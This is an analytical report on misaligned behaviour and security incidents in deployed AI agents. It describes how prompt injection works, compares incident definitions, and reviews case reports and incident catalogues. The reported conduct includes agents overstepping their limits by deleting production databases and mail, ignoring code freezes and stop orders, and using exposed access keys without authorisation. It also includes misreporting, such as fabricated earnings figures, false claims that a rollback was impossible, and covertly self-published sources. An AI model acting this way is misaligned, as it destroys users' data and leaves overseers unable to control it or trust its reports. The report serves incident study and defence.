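# Misaligned behaviour and security incidents in deployed AI agents: what the evidence shows

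## What counts as a security incident and what counts as misaligned behaviour

An AI agent is software built around a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and choose its next step from what they return. People use agents to write and run code, answer email, pay bills and change server settings. A long-horizon agent may work on one task for hours or days with little human input. When an agent fails, it can delete a folder that has no backup or send money to a stranger.

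Security specialists usually start by asking how an attacker got in. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems do what their developers and users intend, start from an agent that did something nobody had asked for. The same event may be a breach to the first group, misaligned behaviour to the second and an accident to the person who set up the machine. Any comparison of the risks needs agreed definitions first, because the number of incidents depends on what counts as one.

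### How an agent acts, and how text can steer it

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes agents as models connected to tools and built to act across many steps on their own. An agent runs in a loop, in which a program gives the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. The model writes a reply, which may include a request in a fixed format to open a web page, run a command or send a message. The program carries out that action, adds the result to the text and returns the full text to the model for its next reply. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit of time or money.

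What an agent can access depends on its credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and access tokens that a user or administrator has given it. A mail server sends a message when it receives a valid token, and it cannot check whether the user wanted the message sent. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, distinguishes an account's permission to use a tool from what the task authorises the agent to do with it. For example, a purchasing agent's task may authorise it to compare offers but not to place an order, even if its account permits both.

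A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single sequence of text. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight than the contents of a web page, but this is a learned tendency, not a strict barrier like the one that stops a database from running a customer's name as a command. Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker puts an instruction in something the agent will probably read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. The user then asks for something harmless that leads the agent to that text. The model treats the planted instruction as part of its task and writes a matching tool request, which the program carries out with the user's credentials. The attacker does not need to steal a password or touch the victim's computer. The damage depends on what else the agent can do. An agent that can read a malicious page but cannot send data, make payments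 or delete anything is of little use to the attacker.

Attackers can also use a poisoned component, which is a tool, plug-in or software package that is malicious from the start, or that its supplier or an intruder makes malicious after the user has approved it. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a summary for lawyers, these agencies count external data sources, third-party tools and memory systems among the parts that increase an agent's exposure to attack.

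### One invoice, three causes

Suppose a small firm gives an agent access to its email, customer list and accounts, and the bookkeeper asks it to send the March invoice to a customer called Harlow. The invoice, which includes Harlow's prices and bank details, goes to a stranger instead. This could have happened in at least three ways.

An attacker may have emailed the firm a week earlier and included a line, in white text on a white background, saying that all invoices for Harlow now go to a new address. The agent searches the inbox for Harlow, reads the line and follows it. A mail plug-in that copies every outgoing message to the plug-in's developer would have done the same harm without any planted text.

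In another version of the case, nobody attacked. The customer list still holds an address that Harlow gave up last year and another company has since taken over, and whoever installed the agent let it send mail without asking for confirmation. The agent does exactly what the bookkeeper requested. This case combines an honest mistake with a misconfiguration, which is a set-up of tools, credentials or network access that lets an agent do more than its task needs. Such set-ups seem to be common. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* reports the agencies' warning in May that most organisations give agents far more access than they can safely monitor or control.

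In the last version, the firm has a rule that invoices go only to addresses that a colleague has marked as verified. Nobody has marked Harlow's address, and the colleague is on leave. The agent finds an address on the web, marks it as verified itself and sends the invoice, but the address belongs to a different Harlow. There was no hostile text, and the list was correct until the agent changed it. This is misaligned behaviour, meaning an action that goes against the evident intentions of the user or developer without an attacker directing it. It doesn't require malice or any aim beyond finishing the job.

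The three versions look the same in the mail server's log, which shows one message, one valid token and one wrong recipient each time. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what the agent read, what permissions it had and which steps it took. Even then, a case can have more than one cause. The agent that marked the address could do so only because someone had given it write access to the list, so a security specialist could correctly classify the case as a misconfiguration.

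This dispute arose over one of the test breaches of 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a hacking exercise with a prompt that said there was no internet access and set no limits on which systems Claude could enter. The machines were online, and Claude treated the real systems it met as part of the exercise. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes the event as a clear case of unauthorised resource acquisition, in which the model continued after its own reasoning had identified a problem. The two readings are compatible, but if the second is accurate, the false prompt explains why Claude started without fully explaining why it continued.

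One way out is to stop asking for a single cause. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, splits the chance that an agent does something outside its permitted scope at a given attempt into two factors:

e = a × b

Here *a* is the probability that the agent tries an out-of-scope action at that attempt, and *b* is the probability that the environment lets the action take effect. If the invoicing agent tries to use an unverified address in 2 per cent of its attempts and nothing stops it, *e* is 2 per cent. If the mail server checks the list and lets only one in twenty such messages through, *e* falls to 0.1 per cent, although the agent has not improved. Training and instructions mostly affect *a*, while permissions and isolation mostly affect *b*. Bouke warns that the split does not divide blame cleanly, because what an agent tries depends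 partly on what its environment offers. The split does explain why the two professions can attribute the same event to different causes. In 20 of the 22 incident reports he audited, the environment had allowed the out-of-scope effect.

When an attacker tells an agent to break into a company's network, the case fits none of the three versions, because the agent does what its user wants. The comparison that follows excludes this kind of misuse.

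### The definitions in use

*Scheming* is the narrowest of the current terms. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, defines it as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A system is covert if it conceals its activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight, and misaligned if its goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers. The study uses a wider term, "scheming-related", for behaviour that has only one of these features or could be a precursor to scheming. Its list of behaviours is looser than its definition, because it counts a single action against the user's intentions or company policy as misalignment, although a transcript shows only the action and the goal has to be inferred.

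OpenAI uses a much wider term, "misalignment". Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the company's definition as behaviour that is not consistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, together with six case reports. In one case, described in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a user wanted a company's earnings figures. The model searched for exposed access keys, used them without authorisation, still failed to get the figures and made them up. In another, a model had worked out an answer about lake sizes. When the user asked for a source, the model uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it, without telling the user. A security team would care about the unauthorised use of access keys but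 hardly at all about the lake case. Yet the lake case is arguably both covert and misaligned, which would make it scheming on the London definition. This suggests that the definition sets a low bar for such an alarming word.

The newest term, *control incident*, comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence" here simply means AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the wording to an executive order that tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the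 task or secure human oversight. Those limits may be explicit or implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. According to a footnote, an action that results from prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model therefore counts as instructed.

A second footnote compares a control incident, where the AI system is the source, with the existing legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its information is the target. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers without being asked to. A control incident can also have no cyber element, as with an unauthorised payment. The agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error, so an event can still count as a control incident when the system was badly set up.

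This table applies the definitions to the invented invoices as literally as possible. The last row repeats the third version, except that after sending the invoice, the agent also reports that a colleague had verified the address.

| What happened | Cybersecurity incident (US law) | Control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Misalignment (OpenAI, as in Gulf News) | Scheming (Shaffer Shane and colleagues) |
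|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys a planted line | Yes | No, an adversary directed it | Yes, on the wording | No, it hid nothing |
| Old address, no confirmation step | Arguably, since confidential data leaked | No, it kept to its limits | Hardly, it followed instructions | No |
| Agent marks the address as verified | Yes, it broke a security policy | Yes, if significant | Yes | No, only "scheming-related" |
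| The same, with a false report | Yes | Yes, if significant | Yes | Yes |

The sharpest disagreement is over the planted line. The TechRadar article, whose author co-founded the security company Mitiga, calls the US document's exclusion of it a blind spot. A specialist at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, makes a more practical objection in a sponsored article reported by Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. When an incident happens, he says, the agent's intent is usually unknown, and the investigator has only an identity, its permissions and a log of actions. Both men have a commercial interest, but this objection holds for the first hours of an investigation. Anyone deciding later whether to repair the model or the mail filter needs to distinguish instructed from uninstructed behaviour. The agencies drew that distinction less firmly in May, when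 their guidance, as Mondaq summarises it, classed both agents that act unexpectedly and agents that attackers can exploit as behaviour risks.

The October document is voluntary and addresses mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it "may also apply" to those who deploy them. Its ten practices run from preparation to reporting. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to give agents only the access that the task needs, to restrict the network to a list of approved addresses, and to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the later stages, in which operators keep tamper-resistant logs (including the tool calls that a control refused), shut down the affected runs, notify the parties whose systems the agent compromised, and replay the incident to check that the new controls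 would have caught it. According to the article, the definitions are likely to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires even though they are voluntary.

How a company defines an incident already affects what the public learns. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and the company did not disclose it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The September framework is meant to cover such cases.

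### Harm, setting and rate

Definitions of "incident" set different thresholds. According to Eurasia Review, the OECD uses the word only for events that cause actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". US agencies can count an event as a "control incident" even if it affects no outside party, and they call an event that only came close a "near-miss". Bouke includes attempts that had no effect. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop discussed the need for consistent terms. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports plans for separate guidance on attacks and on malfunctions.

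A safer test is whether a real party suffered a consequence. If Harlow's bank details reached a stranger, that is realised harm. If a researcher plants the white line in her own inbox and films the agent following it, that is a demonstrated attack, which proves that the product has the weakness but not that any criminal has used it. Much of the evidence on prompt injection consists of demonstrated attacks.

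Deployment means use for real work, whether by customers or by a developer's own staff, and excludes training runs and tests. Testers often remove protections on purpose. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8 per cent), after giving the agents open internet access and disabling some of the developers' safeguards. That rate applies to those conditions and is not the failure rate of a product on sale.

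That figure at least has a denominator, the number of sessions, users or agents among which the counted events occurred. Many figures don't. ITPro reports that OpenAI found 27 instances of a model editing the summaries that carried its work forward. That count would be alarming if it came from a hundred sessions, but much less so if it came from ten million. OpenAI cautioned that its six reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs.

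Even a proper rate depends on how long the agents were allowed to keep trying. In Bouke's model each attempt can end the run through permitted completion (probability *s*), a safe stop in which the agent gives up or asks a human (*g*), an out-of-scope effect (*e*), or a monitor that shuts it down (*d*). With *h* as the sum of the four, and all of them constant, the chance of an out-of-scope effect within K attempts is

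F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Suppose two agents never give up and have no monitor. The first has a 1 per cent chance per attempt of finishing properly and a 1 per cent chance of overstepping, while for the second both chances are 10 per cent. Within ten attempts, the first oversteps in about 9 per cent of runs and the second in about 45 per cent. With unlimited attempts, both reach 50 per cent, because finishing properly and overstepping are equally likely at each attempt. If the task cannot be finished within the rules, *s* is zero and the long-run chance of overstepping becomes e / (e + g + d). This is 100 per cent for any agent that sometimes oversteps, never gives up and has no monitor.

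## Case reports of agents that caused harm in ordinary use

Six accidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to reconstruct at least part of what happened. In each, the agent was doing ordinary work for the people who had set it up, and nobody has shown that an attacker was involved. In four cases, the victims wrote their own accounts. The other two accidents happened inside Amazon and Meta and are known only from short company statements and press reports based on insiders and internal documents.

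### A deletion during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs that users describe in plain language. He had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent was to change nothing without his permission. During the freeze the agent deleted the app's production database, which held the live data. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. But he tried the rollback and it worked, according to his posts, as reported in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin said the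 records were real but the app was a demo, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

At the time, Replit used a single database for each app's previews, tests and live use. Lemkin did not know this and thought the agent was working on a draft, but it could access the live records. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. SaaStr maintains that Replit's architecture could not enforce a freeze, and The Register quotes Lemkin complaining on 20 July that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he posted about the problem.

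Fortune (2025) quotes a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. He announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database. Art Poghosyan, who heads the security company Britive, also treats the case as a failure of permissions. TechTarget's *News brief* summarises his view that companies are applying access rules designed for human staff to software that works at machine speed. In Lemkin's harsher account, the agent ignored his orders and then lied.

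The first half of that charge is well supported. Lemkin said he repeated an order eleven times in capital letters, though it isn't certain which order he meant. SaaStr connects the warnings with code changes during the freeze, while The Register quotes the remark directly after mentioning a database of 4,000 people that the agent had made up. But nobody disputes that Lemkin ordered a freeze, and Masad acknowledged the complaint about it.

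The evidence that the agent lied is weaker. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its claim about the rollback may have been a bad guess. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also covered database changes. Many readers took it as proof of intent that the agent, under questioning, admitted to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking" when database queries came back empty. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, thinks extracting such admissions is a bad idea. In *Do not yell at the language model*, he recalls that Lemkin even had the agent write an apology to Replit's support team. A model asked to explain a disaster produces text that fits the accusation, and it has little to go on except the transcript, which the user can also read. This agent had just been wrong about the rollback, a fact that could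 be checked, and its statements about its own motives deserve even less trust.

The command that caused the damage would be better evidence. If the agent explicitly ordered the deletion of all data in tables it had already identified as live, while the freeze was still in its input, "disregard" is a fair word. It may instead have run something routine, such as a test that first resets the database. That would still have broken the freeze, but the data would have been lost through a mistake about which database the test used. This second explanation is at least plausible because, according to The Register, Lemkin later found that Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database.

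### Two assistants that lost part of their context

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and acts through the user's accounts. She asked it to look at a second inbox and propose emails to archive or delete, but added, "don't action until I tell you to." This arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting emails. TechBriefly (2026) reports that more than 200 were lost. The accident became famous partly because of Yue's job.

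The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Yue's posts on his weblog. In the screenshots that Willison (2026) describes, Yue asked at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it kept issuing commands. One command, which the agent had labelled a "nuclear option", would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there.

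Yue's explanation was *compaction*. A model can take in only a limited length of text, so when a conversation approaches the limit, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger this and that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. If so, the instruction was no longer in the model's input when it began deleting her mail, and "disregard" is the wrong word for those first deletions. CoClaw, a community site about OpenClaw, cautions that the public evidence does not independently confirm this cause. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete the emails.

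Losing the first instruction doesn't explain what happened to the stop messages Yue sent after the deletions had begun. The model may have received them and carried on, which would be disobedience by any ordinary standard. Or OpenClaw may have held them back until a chain of commands had finished, in which case the fault lies in its message handling and the model had no chance to obey. The agent's later apology doesn't help much in deciding between these explanations. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes it as replying "I violated it", but Yue had just told it that it had deleted her mail without approval. Someone would have to read the exact text OpenClaw sent to the model before each command to see whether it included the instruction to wait or any of the stop messages.

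Another OpenClaw agent made a costlier mistake at about the same time. Nik Pash, an AI developer, had given his agent, Lobstar Wilde, a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana (SOL), a Twitter account and access to trading services. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash writes that he told the agent to be itself and have fun, whereas ForkLog reports that its task was to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5 per cent of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged online. When a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of the token and then sent its entire holding of about 52 million tokens.

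Pash at first suspected prompt injection, but found that the session had crashed. A tool name had exceeded a 200-character limit, and the model's provider rejected every further request in that session. OpenClaw normally prompts the model to save important facts to disk before compaction, but compaction never ran, so neither did this step. Pash had to start a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading the old conversations. The agent recovered its habit of giving from them, but not the fact that its wallet already contained a large gift. It checked the balance only after buying, and in Pash's reconstruction, it assumed the whole balance was what it had just bought.

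Of the six accidents, this one looks most like a plain mistake. Pash had watched the earlier gifts with amusement and forbidden nothing, and only the amount was wrong. But the explanation that the agent mistook its whole balance for the tokens it had bought is inferred from a balance check followed by a transfer. At the price implied by Pash's valuation, $300 buys about 35,000 tokens, so a balance of 52 million should have looked odd. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) cites observers who suspected a decimal or interface error instead. Whatever the model wrote between the balance check and the transfer could help show what went wrong.

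The size of the loss is uncertain too. Pash puts it at $450,000, Whale Alert at $441,788 and ForkLog at about $250,000. The agent had paid nothing for the tokens. Whale Alert reports that the recipient sold some of them for about $40,000. Pash says the publicity then brought in enough trading fees that the wallet ended the day with more than $300,000. Pash benefited from the story, which is a reason to read it with some care.

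### A destroy command that the owner let through

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written configuration and keeps a "state file" listing those that exist. Grigorev published his own account of the events, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

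Grigorev had the new site share infrastructure with the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had recommended keeping them apart. He had also changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the whole platform as missing and began to build it again. Grigorev interrupted this, asked Claude to remove the duplicates and fetched the old Terraform folder. When Claude unpacked the folder, it replaced the new, nearly empty state file with the old one, which listed the real platform. Claude then had trouble deleting the duplicates one by one and proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev found the proposal logical and let Claude run the command.

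The command deleted the database, the network and the load balancers. The database held 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. Amazon's service also deleted the automatic snapshots, as it does whenever a database is deleted. Grigorev upgraded his support contract, which added about 10 per cent to his bill, and Amazon's staff found a snapshot that he could not see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

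He wrote, "This incident was my fault." He no longer lets agents execute Terraform commands, and he keeps backups that a destroy command cannot delete. Fortune (2026) also identifies a small set-up mistake on a new laptop as the root cause, and Tom's Hardware classifies the case as improper supervision.

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev again declined to blame Claude. He said he had been running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts, which strengthens the case for misconfiguration. But he also said he had explicitly told it that this was production, that it should delete only the new resources, and that it should show him the list first. His earlier account does not mention these instructions. If he gave them in those words, the agent effectively broke them, even though he had since agreed to the command.

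How to judge Claude's action depends largely on what it had read in the unpacked state file. Terraform prints a list of what it is about to delete, but Grigorev's timeline mentions the auto-approve option, which removes the pause for confirmation. With that option, Claude would normally have seen the list only after the deletion. If its earlier output mentioned the production database in that file and it still proposed the destroy command, it had the relevant information when it acted against an order. If it had never looked inside the file, it was careless in the same way as Grigorev, who hadn't noticed the swap either.

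### Amazon and Meta blame people

The outage linked to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, is the least well documented of the six cases. In December 2025 a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was interrupted. The Financial Times later reported, citing four people, that engineers had let Kiro make changes without oversight. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* relays the central allegation that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder, also citing the newspaper, says the outage lasted 13 hours. A senior employee told the Financial Times that there had been two such outages and, as quoted by The Stack, called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

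Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not to AI. According to the rebuttal, the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* also reports Amazon saying that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. According to The Stack, Amazon said that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that this was "not an AI autonomy issue". The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

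The two sides also disagree about the second outage. The Decoder reports that Amazon first said the outage had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage hardly conflict. In terms of Bouke's split, Amazon explains why a deletion could take effect (*b*), and the newspaper's sources explain why anything tried to delete the environment (*a*). Amazon doesn't say in its rebuttal what the engineer had asked Kiro to do or what Kiro did. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and The Decoder quotes its remark that AI's involvement was a coincidence. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, but calling AI's involvement a coincidence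 assumes that an engineer would have done so to fix the same fault.

The request to Kiro, its confirmation settings and the record of approvals would largely settle this dispute. If the engineer approved a deletion, or switched off the confirmation prompts and asked for a rebuild, Amazon is right. If the engineer asked for a small repair, the newspaper's sources have the stronger case. Amazon probably has these records, because it says it reviews every incident internally. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells Kiro, and the employees who contradict it are anonymous.

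In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer had an in-house agent analyse it. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, writes that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that an employee who followed it exposed company and user data for about two hours to colleagues who weren't authorised to see it. Meta classed the event as SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

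All these outlets called the agent "rogue". Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, replied that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". She said the employee knew the answer came from a bot because a footer marked it as automated, and that further checks would have prevented the exposure. Meta said no user data was mishandled, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

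Clayton is right that, in the last step, a person made the change that exposed the data. But posting to a forum is also an action, and her description is an odd fit for an answer that nobody had approved for publication. "Without approval" can mean that the engineer had told the agent to ask first, in which case the post was misaligned behaviour. It can also mean only that nobody had considered whether the agent might post, which looks more like a poor default setting. The engineer's request and the tool's posting permissions would show which it was. The bad advice is a separate fault in either case, and a human expert could have given it too.

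### What one case can establish

A case report can establish that something happened, and it is most reliable when parties with different interests agree. Lemkin and Masad both say that Replit's agent deleted live data, and Meta confirmed its incident while disputing what to call it. Third-party records also help. Amazon's support staff found the request to delete Grigorev's database and snapshots, and anyone can look up Lobstar Wilde's transfer on the blockchain. Press reports alone are weaker evidence. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 reported incidents against the most detailed sources they could find. They had to correct 76, usually in a number, a date or a model's name, and found 2 that the sources contradicted. One of these was reported under a headline that said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television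 show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

These case reports can't show how often agents cause harm. Nobody knows how many inboxes OpenClaw tidied that February without incident, or how many it emptied for people whose jobs were not prominent enough to attract news coverage. Victims publish when they have a good story or an audience, and large companies seldom disclose their own incidents. The Kiro outage, for example, became public because employees talked to a newspaper.

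The agent's reason is even harder to determine. A complete transcript can show that an order was in the model's input when it issued the harmful command, but none of these six accounts shows even that. One run also cannot show whether the model regularly overrides such orders or slipped once. Testing this requires putting a model in the same situation many times, with and without the order, as researchers have begun to do in the laboratory.

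## What catalogues of agent incidents count

Six accidents cannot show which causes of harm are common. That requires collecting many reports and sorting them by the same rules, which two groups did for agents in the autumn of 2026. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents 487 records. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports, then rebuilt some of the incidents in the laboratory. They kept 199 reports for a catalogue named after their software, ROGUE-AI. In both collections, published attacks are mostly demonstrations without a victim, but the two groups report very different figures for how much of the real harm involved an attacker.

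### General databases of AI incidents

Older collections cover all kinds of AI. Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, whose editors group all reports of the same event under one incident number. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026, ending at 1618. The editors also accept events that are not known to have harmed anyone, such as the unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1633*).

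The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to classify clusters of news articles as describing an incident, a hazard or neither, and to write the summaries, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It does not verify the underlying reports. For example, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes a 30-hour outage at a rental-software company to an agent that misinterpreted a routine task. The event qualifies as an incident because harm followed, whatever the cause.

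The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository, both depend on the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the Database as unrepresentative, because almost all its reports come from English-language media and only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the incidents with "agent" in the title, 16 in the Database and 20 in AIAAIC, and found only six in both.

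The same researchers drew 695 agent incidents from the two repositories. Their definition is broad enough to include the Bing chatbot that declared its love to a journalist in 2023, though it changed nothing outside the conversation. When they sampled 280 of the 2,775 entries their search had excluded, they found 23 more agent incidents. At that rate, all 2,775 entries would contain about 230.

Entries based on press reports also lack the information most useful to an investigator. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies this as activity logs, details of the system and information about its tools. Without these, an editor can record that an agent sent an invoice to a stranger but often can't explain why it did so.

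### How an event enters an agent catalogue

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, threat reports, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates, and merging duplicates left 487 records. Each record had to have a source they had opened and a word-for-word quotation from it. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source.

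Kumar and colleagues label each record separately for who acted, how the event became public and whether a real party suffered a consequence. This matters for cases like EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. A crafted email could make the assistant send out private data. The researchers called it a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues code it as a demonstration because nobody has documented harm to a customer.

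In 380 of the 487 records, the AI system itself acted. In most of the others, it was the target of an attack or a person acted on its output. Of the 380, 44 concern robots, driverless vehicles and similar machines that do not run on generative models. A generative agent acted in the remaining 336, and 81 of these (24 per cent) involved actual harm. Each record counts equally in that percentage, whether it covers a single emptied inbox or a malware campaign with thousands of downloads.

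For ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues had AI agents search the web in six rounds and check each report against its sources. An event qualifies if an agent built on a language model took an action through a tool, the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, and the first report appeared between January 2025 and October 2026. Demonstrations count only if they were done on shipped products rather than research prototypes.

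Wang and colleagues had 244 verified incidents after removing the two contradicted reports and seven that remained unconfirmed. They then dropped another 45. They kept only cases in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm and which they could reconstruct without training a model, and they excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and agents that did what a malicious owner wanted. Of the remaining 199 incidents, 29 rest on news reports alone.

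### Attacks that researchers showed and harm that people suffered

Most of the Registry's 336 records describe weaknesses. Of these, 164 are reports of a vulnerability in a product, usually made to its vendor, and 78 are research demonstrations. Only 3 of those 242 records involved realised harm, compared with 78 of the other 94, which cover attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary. The overall share with realised harm, 24 per cent, therefore depends on how many vulnerability reports and demonstrations the Registry contains. If security researchers produced more of them, the share would fall even if agents were no safer.

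The same effect can produce a convincing but misleading link between autonomy and harm. Realised harm occurs in 8 per cent of the Registry's records on simple assistants and in 54 per cent of those on fully autonomous agents. But 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents come from attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary, where harm is the normal outcome, compared with 7 of the 83 on assistants. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every group had the same mix of disclosure routes, they got 42 per cent for assistants, 41 for agents that need approval, 34 for semi-autonomous agents and 45 for fully autonomous ones. Autonomy may still affect how often harm occurs, but these data are not enough to establish that.

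ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents divide into 72 that caused harm in the wild, 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 28 cases from vendors' own evaluations and 10 attack campaigns described in threat reports. The demonstrations and the real harm had largely different causes. An attacker was involved in 88 of the 89 demonstrations, and 76 were prompt injection. Only two of the 72 cases of harm in the wild were prompt injection, and 62 involved no attacker.

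Prompt injection is the most common problem across all 199 incidents, with 82 cases (41 per cent), but it ranks near the bottom among those in which someone lost something. Part of this difference arises because researchers look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so their demonstrations consist of attacks regardless of what goes wrong in practice.

Tests for agents can have this bias too. Kumar and colleagues compared their catalogue with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases, and found that every case starts with an instruction planted by an attacker. Their full catalogue contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered. An agent could therefore pass every InjecAgent test and still fail when no attacker is involved, for example by deleting the wrong database.

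### Sorting the harm that had no attacker

Wang and colleagues assigned each incident one root cause. The table uses this report's terms for prompt injection and poisoned components, and its last row combines the remaining causes.

| Root cause | What the agent did | All 199 incidents | The 72 in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Followed planted text as an instruction | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step that a human process would have checked | 27 | 21 |
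| Goal overreach | Left its scope, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 | 7 |
| Poisoned component, fabrication and others | Trusted a malicious tool, invented facts, made an error worse or yielded to persuasion | 30 | 9 |

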